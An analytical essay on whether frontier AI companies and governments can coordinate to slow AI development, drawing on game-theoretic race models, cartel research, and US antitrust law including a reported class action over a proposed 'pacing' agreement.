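Besides admitting evaluators, Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of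 its most senior people. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

These are real sacrifices, and Anthropic says that no safety or security incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet when Lifland put the postponement into a model of AI progress, it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (he thinks this is a slight underestimate). The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. So the delay may be a large sacrifice for Anthropic, as Amodei says, but it gives the world very little extra time.

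Waiting periods do better in Lifland's model:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are the middle of a very wide range, and they are generous because the first row assumes that the 14-day rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and the second assumes that the longer rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the longest delay in the table is less than half of the year Amodei gave as the minimum worth having. The difference between the two rows also helps explain why he wants a law. A firm that waited 90 days alone could lose its place at the front, but if everyone had to wait, no American firm would fall behind another.

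Nobody has yet shown that progress at any frontier firm has slowed since September. Weeks before announcing the delay, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. OpenAI's pause in August had ended before Amodei's first essay appeared. On 29 November, the day before his second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin, although Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace eleven weeks earlier.

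## Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

Many proposals so far try to keep the number of parties small. The draft treaty on superintelligence begins with two governments, national projects would leave one developer in each country, and three companies began planning the standards body. The simplest argument for this is that each additional party is another that might break the agreement. Suppose each party has a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with two parties but only 35 per cent with ten. For ten parties to match the 81 per cent, each would need a 98 per cent chance of keeping the agreement.

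Parties to an AI agreement would not decide independently. In a stag hunt, each party complies because it expects the others to, so they tend to comply together or cheat together. They would also react to the same news, such as a frightening accident or a sudden breakthrough. If ten firms were each 90 per cent likely to comply and always acted alike, the chance that all ten complied would be 90 per cent, the same as for one firm. But if one firm is caught cheating, the other nine have a reason to cheat too, and each becomes less than 90 per cent likely to comply.

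The arithmetic also holds only if one cheat ruins the agreement and firms and governments are equally reliable. If the agreement could survive one cheat, the chance of success with ten parties would be 74 per cent. If it could not, two governments that were each 60 per cent reliable would do about as well as ten firms that were each 90 per cent reliable. So it matters where the 90 per cent figure comes from, and whether it changes with the number and kind of parties.

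### Why small groups cooperate more easily

The classic argument that fewer parties make agreement easier comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When people benefit from something whether or not they help provide it, each would rather leave the work to others. In a small group, a member may get enough of the benefit to make contributing worthwhile, and the others will notice if it doesn't contribute. Neither is likely in a large group. One of two equal AI developers would halve the racing by stopping, while one of ten would reduce it by only a tenth, despite giving up just as much.

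Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied this to states, which have no government above them. He began with the difficulty of reaching an agreement. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to work out what they both wanted. In 1914 many more were involved, and it was much harder even to identify which ones mattered and what their interests were. A larger group is also more likely to include a member that cares little about the future, can't control its own officials, or can't tell whether others are cheating.

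Oye also argues that cheating is harder to punish in a larger group. When there are only two parties, retaliation hurts only the cheat, but if one of twenty cheats and the others retaliate by abandoning the agreement, they also punish nineteen parties that may have done nothing wrong, and cheating can spread. This problem is especially serious in AI, because a firm that resumed racing to punish OpenAI would be racing against every other firm too. A body that could fine OpenAI alone would solve the problem, and Oye thinks shared institutions can help large groups in this way, but the parties would first have to cooperate to create one.

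He also warned that members usually gain less from a smaller agreement, and that outsiders harmed by it may try to undermine it. Two countries can benefit from opening their markets to each other even if nobody else joins, but a single supplier outside an embargo on military technology can sell the target what it needs. An AI agreement is more like the embargo, since one capable developer outside it could be enough to restart the race.

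In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) proved for a simple prisoner's dilemma with many players that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. But he found that how small depends on the problem, since three countries are sometimes too many and 200 are sometimes few enough. So whether an AI agreement has two parties or ten could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

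### Why two can be a bad number

Olson's argument is about parties that care only about their own payoffs. Rivals may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with each other. In the earlier stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each party and racing alone is worth 4. If A subtracts a quarter of B's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth only 3.75 to A, but racing alone is still worth 4 because B gets nothing. If B makes the same comparison, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A party that cared only about the gap in payoffs would see no benefit in an agreement, since that gap is zero whether both race or both hold back.

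Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but matter much less when there are more than two or when the parties are not already in a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt above, A stops preferring mutual restraint to racing alone if it subtracts only a fifth of B's payoff from its own. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, A would have to subtract four-fifths.

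Having more parties can make agreement easier. Suppose A and B could share research worth 2 points to A and 3 to B. If they are the only two parties, A falls behind its only rival by 1 point and may refuse. If there are ten parties and the other eight get nothing, A's nine rivals gain an average of only a third of a point, so A comes out well ahead of the average and has little reason to refuse just because B gains slightly more.

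However, this reassurance may not extend to a pause in AI development. Having more parties makes it easier to accept an uneven deal with one of them, but a firm that breaks a ten-party pause gets ahead of all nine rivals at once. If it compares itself with the average rival, and the others all get 0, its calculation is the same as with one rival, so breaking the pause is no less tempting.

Political scientists also dispute Snidal's result itself. In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and Snidal responded with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that states compare percentage gains and that new states now mostly appear when an old one breaks up. On those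 assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states grows.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, draws on Powell's work to argue that a state's concern for relative gains depends on how threatened it is, so it may be a mistake to treat that concern as a fixed trait. Anthropic may badly want to beat Google, but the company that comes second can still make a great deal of money. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons has a much better reason to care about its relative position. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have the fewest possible parties, but they may be the two with the most reason to compare themselves with each other.

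### More teams or more hostile teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines the number of competitors and the hostility between them in one formal model. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

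A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the teams' enmity. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Doubling the number of teams therefore has the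 same effect on the chance of disaster as doubling their enmity.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. For small values of µ, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader can set its safety level as high as that gap divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting precautions to overtake it.

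The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1. At this value, the weakest possible team can match the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.4 | Five teams, enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 68% | 54% |
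| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 60% | 39% |

At the same level of enmity, five teams are more dangerous than two. But five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are about as dangerous as two bitter enemies, and five with an enmity of 0.2 are a good deal safer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. By the simplest formula, though, replacing ten firms with two countries would reduce the danger only if enmity rose less than fivefold. That is always the case if the firms' enmity is already above 0.2, because enmity in the model cannot exceed 1. So in this model, fewer parties are safer unless the firms are on fairly good terms.

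The result can also reverse when skill matters much more than recklessness. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's progress. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind could lose by being careful. This seems to be only limited evidence against letting outside evaluators tell firms about each other's progress. The teams make one choice and have no agreement to keep, so they can't use the information to catch cheating.

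### What many teams learn from the winner

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams copy whichever teams are doing well instead of working out the best strategy. A team can follow safety rules, ignore them, or follow them until a rival ignores them. Unsafe teams develop faster by a factor *s* (here a speed, not a safety level) but risk a disaster in which they lose everything they have earned.

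If the race is short and the prize is large, everybody does better in a safe world when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, this is 33 per cent. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the chance of disaster is much higher, because an unsafe team racing against safe ones takes the whole prize. With *N* teams, it has to be above

1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

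The figure is 78 per cent for two teams at the same speed, 94 per cent for five and almost 98 per cent for ten. Between 33 per cent and this figure, teams copy one another and end up in a race that leaves them all worse off. The range is wider for larger groups because they are more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

The conditional strategy doesn't change these thresholds, because by the time a careful team notices its rival cutting corners and does the same, it has already fallen behind in a race where only the winner gets the prize. The strategy helps more in a long race, where the profits along the way matter more than the final prize. Han and colleagues also found that in some long races, society would benefit from more risk-taking. Since Altman expects AGI within weeks, the short race is probably more relevant.

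We can't learn much about real laboratories from these percentages, because the model has 100 players who copy successful players, whereas there are only a few frontier firms, and they plan ahead and talk to one another. But the model gives another reason to expect that good habits alone will not spread through a large field, even if two firms might adopt them.

### Two firms that can watch each other

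The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas real developers can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September, soon after Amodei called for pacing the frontier. They mainly ask whether two firms that care only about profit could pace themselves without government help.

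At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The more capable firm sets the frontier. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, and determines how capable AI can be without danger. While the frontier is above that threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for ever. There is no risk if the firms stay on the threshold, so pacing means developing at speed *g*.

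A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that growth at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, and if both pace, at *g*(α − β). Suppose the hazard, the risk of disaster per unit of time, is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. With a discount rate *r*, and starting level on the threshold, a firm values the two futures at these multiples of its current profit:

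- both pace for ever: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]
- both race for ever: 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), where λ is the danger the firms accept by racing and the right-hand side is the extra growth they get from it. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. With time measured in years, the firms should then prefer to pace if racing carries a risk of disaster of about 5 per cent a year or more.

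The firms may still race, depending on which plans are in equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own plan alone. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 0.15, which is three times the level at which both firms would be better off pacing.

| Hazard per year | Can pacing last? | Can racing last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No | Yes |
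| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | Yes | No |

The two thresholds differ because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps growing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead can slow down until its rival catches up, and then race. If the rival never slows down, the firm earns 0.3396 this way and 0.3448 by racing from the start. It therefore races, though both firms would prefer that both slow down. Above 0.15, the danger is great enough that a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival didn't.

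In the middle row, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In the top row, they are in Deadlock and have no agreement to make, though faster safety research helps them get out of Deadlock. If *g* were 0.8, the two thresholds would fall to 0.02 and 0.06.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the frontier is already far above what safety research can handle, the firms would have to pause for a long time, giving up growth while still living with the danger from existing models. If the gap is too large, they would rather keep racing.

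Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. A disaster would presumably also harm people who own no shares in either firm, so the public might want the firms to pace at a hazard well below 5 per cent. The firms would then be in equilibrium with each other while exposing everyone else to more risk than the public wants, and even a perfect understanding between the two would not reduce that risk.

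### Why hidden progress is dangerous

Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if they discover that a rival has sped up. The threat works best if they find out immediately. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider the case where a new model stays private for a time *L* before its release, so rivals see it only after that delay.

During the delay, a firm that cheats can race while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival notices, the cheat has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), and the rival can only race from behind. If the lead is valuable enough, the threat to race in response no longer deters cheating. Pacing then fails even though both firms would prefer it, which makes the situation much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

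The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the numbers from the table and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about six months if the hazard is 0.055, about a year if it is 0.06, and almost six years if it is 0.1. Above 0.15, pacing can last however long the delay is. So secrecy does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing, and a firm could upset an agreement by keeping its best model private for six months.

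An evaluator who works inside a firm and reports its progress would shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example. Armstrong and colleagues give almost the opposite advice about information, but the models describe different situations. Without an agreement, a firm that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Once firms have agreed to pace, they need the same information to check that the others are complying. An evaluator could therefore make things worse by reporting how close the race was before the firms had agreed to slow down.

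The threat to race for ever is also easier to use with two firms than with ten. As Oye pointed out, retaliation in a larger group harms members that did not cheat as well, and each additional firm is one more that others might wrongly suspect. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results don't show how the number of firms affects agreement.

### Which numbers change when the parties are states

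Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, moving from firms to states would change much more than the number of parties.

A government should care about its citizens' lives as well as profit. If it does, it has more to lose from a disaster than a company has, and it should be willing to slow down at a lower level of risk. But officials can only act on the risk they believe in, and the heads of the frontier firms currently sound more worried than the White House does. The firms may therefore be closer to an agreement, even though they have less to lose.

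The effect of rivalry is harder to predict. Suppose a state suffers more than a firm from its rival's progress, so that β is 0.28 instead of 0.2 and α is still 0.3. Racing together now brings almost no benefit, because each side loses nearly as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own. The hazard at which both sides do better by pacing falls from 0.05 to 0.01, but the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium stays at 0.15. More intense rivalry therefore gives the two sides more to gain from an agreement, but they can still get stuck in a race at the same hazards as before.

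In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more enmity always makes things worse, mainly because the race has a winner. Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete until there is a disaster, so a firm that falls behind can still race and punish the leader. If superintelligence lets one state defeat the other completely, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes the same objection to applying the repeated prisoner's dilemma to war. For states that fear a decisive defeat, Armstrong and colleagues' model is probably the better guide.

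States can probably also hide their progress for longer than companies can. A company reveals its progress when it sells its models, and its engineers change jobs and talk. A secret government project needs no customers and can stop its staff from leaving with what they know. But governments also have spies, so a rival may discover the progress sooner than either side expects. It is even less clear whether states or companies are more patient. Investors may want quick returns, but a president has to think about the next election. A Chinese leader doesn't face one, but may still expect the next American president to abandon the deal.

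Governments have one clear advantage in that they can change some of these numbers. They can raise *g* by funding safety research, or reduce what a firm gains from its own progress by punishing it for racing.

### Newcomers

An agreement that starts with two parties may end up needing more. If the leading firms slowed to half speed while everyone else continued at full speed, Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind on average, would catch up in 14 months. The best open-weight models, about four months behind, would catch up in eight. Both would take longer if the followers slowed down too.

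In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower adds no risk until it reaches the frontier, and the leader can safely let it catch up if it will then agree to pace. So a small group could begin without everyone else, as long as it had a way to admit newcomers later. Developers of open-weight models would be particularly hard to admit, because they can't take back a model they have published, and other people can keep improving it whether or not the developer has joined.

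States other than the United States and China also want a say. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) criticises Western governments for seeing only a contest between those two countries. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, the African Union and the G20. They found that these very different bodies had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountable algorithms and data protection, without negotiating them together. This suggests that agreement among many parties is possible. But these priorities are much easier to agree on than a limit on capability, because a country that protects its citizens' data doesn't give its rivals a chance to overtake it.

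A leader could also try to persuade newcomers to stay out. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research might have caused. If either breaks the bargain, the race resumes.

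In the model, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up if ordinary AI isn't very profitable. But if ordinary AI is valuable enough, the laggard keeps researching no matter how small its chance of winning, because it can still use what it discovers. A long lead then doesn't end the race, and it can make matters worse, because a leader that feels safe has less reason to share anything.

When ordinary AI is fairly valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. Both sides accept the bargain when the gap is two discoveries, but the leader refuses when it is three or more. Lowering the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the bargain impossible at any distance, because although the laggard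 is then happy to stay out, the leader no longer worries enough about a race to accept the bargain.

Stafford and Trager also asked why the leader wouldn't simply pay the laggard. A laggard that stops researching and gets only money falls further behind every year, until it can't credibly threaten to race and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Shared discoveries, by contrast, keep it close enough to rejoin the race. Payments can still work in some cases, particularly if progress is slow. A bargain to share discoveries can hold even when one side can't see whether the other is cheating, for example if transformative AI is a long way off or secret research is very likely to cause a damaging accident.

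Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several other countries were close enough to building a bomb to be worth persuading, and they insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return, which the final treaty of 1968 promised. About 40 countries could now make nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue a bomb, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

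The bargain would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear technology. A power station and a bomb are different objects, but the methods that improve an office assistant may also help to build superintelligence. The United States would also have to reverse much of its export policy towards China. Because the leader would still be working towards transformative AI, the bargain would slow development only if the leader used the lack of competition to be more careful.

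The model also includes only one laggard. The leader could easily share knowledge with a second or a tenth, but it would have to trust every one of them to stay out of the race. Developers of open-weight models would be the worst partners, because anything the leader taught them could soon be in a model that everyone else could download.

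## Whether competing firms can bind one another

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can pace themselves without government help if each soon finds out when the other speeds up. In the United States, an understanding like that could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company can slow down on its own for any reason, as OpenAI did in August, but if it agrees with its competitors that they will slow down too, it may have formed a cartel.

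### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

Members of an output cartel agree to produce less, which raises the price, and no member loses customers to its rivals because they are holding back too. A pact to slow down AI would limit how fast products improve rather than how much the firms sell. Subscribers would pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have given them, and they couldn't switch to a better one. The firms would also save some of the large sums they spend on keeping up with each other, so even a sincere agreement would look suspicious to a regulator.

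If competitors simply agree to raise prices or restrict output, which lawyers call a naked restraint, American courts condemn the agreement without asking about the firms' reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harms competition. The firms can then point to benefits, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

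Safety counts as a benefit only if it improves what customers get from competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. If AI companies defended a slowdown as a way to save lives, courts would probably reject that defence too. The companies would do better to argue that testing makes their models more reliable and so more attractive to customers, but that argument is much harder to make for a general slowdown.

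Safety standards usually survive antitrust challenges, although they too keep some products off the market. A wiring standard lets customers trust any cable that meets it, and manufacturers can still compete on price and quality. But courts look closely at how competitors write them. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The steel makers lost in the Supreme Court in 1988. A standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the same suspicion if only large companies could afford its tests.

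No court seems to have applied these principles to an AI slowdown, but four possible agreements would probably rank as follows, from safest to riskiest.

| Agreement | What it restricts | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Nothing that customers buy | Usually lawful |
| Common tests | How firms check their models | Usually lawful if the process is open and fair |
| Joint release delay | When customers can buy a model | Risky, but defensible if the tests need the time |
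| Cap on the rate of progress | How good any firm's models can become | Very close to an output cartel |

Sharing research is safest partly because Congress has encouraged it since 1984. Courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in advance pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of the usual triple. Sharing a method for detecting deception in models would be easy to defend. Sharing training schedules would be much harder to defend, because a firm that knows its rival's next model is six months away has less reason to hurry. Unfortunately, firms also need to know each other's schedules to pace themselves.

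A common test carries little legal risk if each firm decides for itself what to do about the results. The risk grows if the firms agree not to release any model that fails. A joint delay of 60 days might be lawful if the shared tests really take that long, but without the tests it is an agreement to withhold a product.

Antitrust authorities have acted against competing firms for agreeing to limit technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled without admitting fault. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A cap on AI is meant to make people safer, whereas those agreements made the air dirtier, but it raises a similar legal concern because competitors would be promising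 not to outdo one another.

So the agreements that would slow the race most are the hardest to defend. They would also be the hardest to enforce, since a court will not make anyone honour an illegal contract.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the companies made subscriptions worth less by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required.

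*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press coverage and the executives' public statements, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

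Amodei had written that some of the conversations he wanted would need a government waiver. The plaintiffs argue that this shows the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead without a waiver is evidence of intent. The first inference is unfair to careful companies, which often ask permission for things that turn out to be legal. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that three of the companies were in contact. But they may have been discussing common tests, which the law allows, and SpaceXAI was not one of the three.

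To win, the plaintiffs need to prove an agreement, though not a signed contract. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than similar behaviour, because competitors often react in the same way to the same news. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and proposing restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors went along with most of it, and the Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation was enough for a conspiracy. Amodei's rivals also accepted an invitation that everybody could see, but its terms were vague, and Musk's endorsement named no date, model or limit.

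Promises firm enough to reassure the other firms would also give antitrust plaintiffs the evidence they need to prove an agreement. A conditional promise such as "We will wait if you do" could help two firms in a stag hunt, where each prefers to wait if the other will, but it is especially risky because it closely resembles an offer to make such an agreement.

The plaintiffs would also find it hard to show that they had lost anything by 18 September, since no one had shown that the alleged pact had delayed any model. They are seeking triple damages and an injunction, and for the injunction they need to show only that harm is likely. The injunction would also matter more to the companies, because an order against coordinating could end the plan, while companies of this size could afford the damages. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million,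 or $720 million when tripled.

The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding the pace of AI development among themselves, as would some people who badly want a slowdown. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption. Nor do they claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies governed its safety.

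The case is at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it can proceed or whether the four can represent other subscribers. In a separate case, a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim against Microsoft over OpenAI's use of its cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal is only mildly encouraging for the AI companies, because courts treat a deal between a supplier and its customer more leniently than one between direct competitors.

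### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and thought the government could grant it without joining the talks. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrower waiver would let the firms discuss a limit on progress, but they could still be sued for adopting it.

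The administration replied that this was "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already said much the same in September. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion when he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He has a point about the combination, because regulation can keep newcomers out and an exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other.

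Another senior US official was less hostile, and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The EU antitrust chief's view that competition in AI mitigates risk also matters to American firms, because they sell in Europe, where an exemption from Congress would not protect them.

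Congress came closer to exempting AI companies from antitrust law than the public argument suggests. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It had evidently not become law by the time of the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs say that Congress has enacted no exemption. Passing one now would be difficult. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

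### Whether firms need protection

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts say whether a safety slowdown needs special treatment. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another conceded that firms might avoid some useful cooperation for fear of lawsuits, but still didn't want to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions".

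Others also think that firms can already do a good deal. Miller, a practising lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but also propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington takes the lead. Altman seemed to share some of this confidence when he said that OpenAI could start without an exemption.

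Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Altman meant work that would give the public confidence in the companies, such as admitting evaluators, which a firm can do alone. Amodei also wanted common limits on progress, which are at the legally riskier end of the table. One of the Chamber's experts thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, existing law is adequate for research and tests but not for a slowdown.

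Guidance would only partly solve this. The Justice Department can send a company a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Neither would have stopped four subscribers from suing. Firms also have less general advice to rely on since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would still help, because a judge would probably look more favorably on a plan that the Justice Department had reviewed and not challenged.

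An older law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, offers a stronger option. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies. Government officials chair the meetings at which the companies draw it up, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Such an agreement would suit a slowdown fairly well and would partly address Rowley's complaint about private deals. But the president would first have to find that conditions may directly threaten national defence, and Trump, who dismisses warnings about AI, seems unlikely to do so.

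### How long cartels last

Even a lawful agreement might collapse. The best evidence comes from ordinary cartels, most of which had no court to enforce their agreements. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed decades of research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that the average cartel lasted about five years, though many broke up within a year and others lasted for decades. Since Amodei wants only an extra year or two, an average cartel would last long enough.

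That figure is more encouraging than the common belief that cartels always collapse, but it is probably too optimistic for AI. Researchers can study a cartel only if it left records or was caught, so they miss most of the attempts that failed before an agreement took effect. Price-fixing also raises its members' profits almost at once, while a firm that delays its best model gives up sales now for the sake of safety later.

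Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating destroyed some cartels, but that newcomers and changing conditions were bigger problems. AI has plenty of both. Chinese and open-weight developers are only months behind, and a more efficient method could make a limit on training outdated as soon as it was found. The firms would then have to renegotiate the limit, and the firm that found the method would want different terms from the rest. Ferguson worries about barriers to entry, but rules that kept newcomers out would also help a safety agreement last, for the same reason they would help a price-fixing cartel last.

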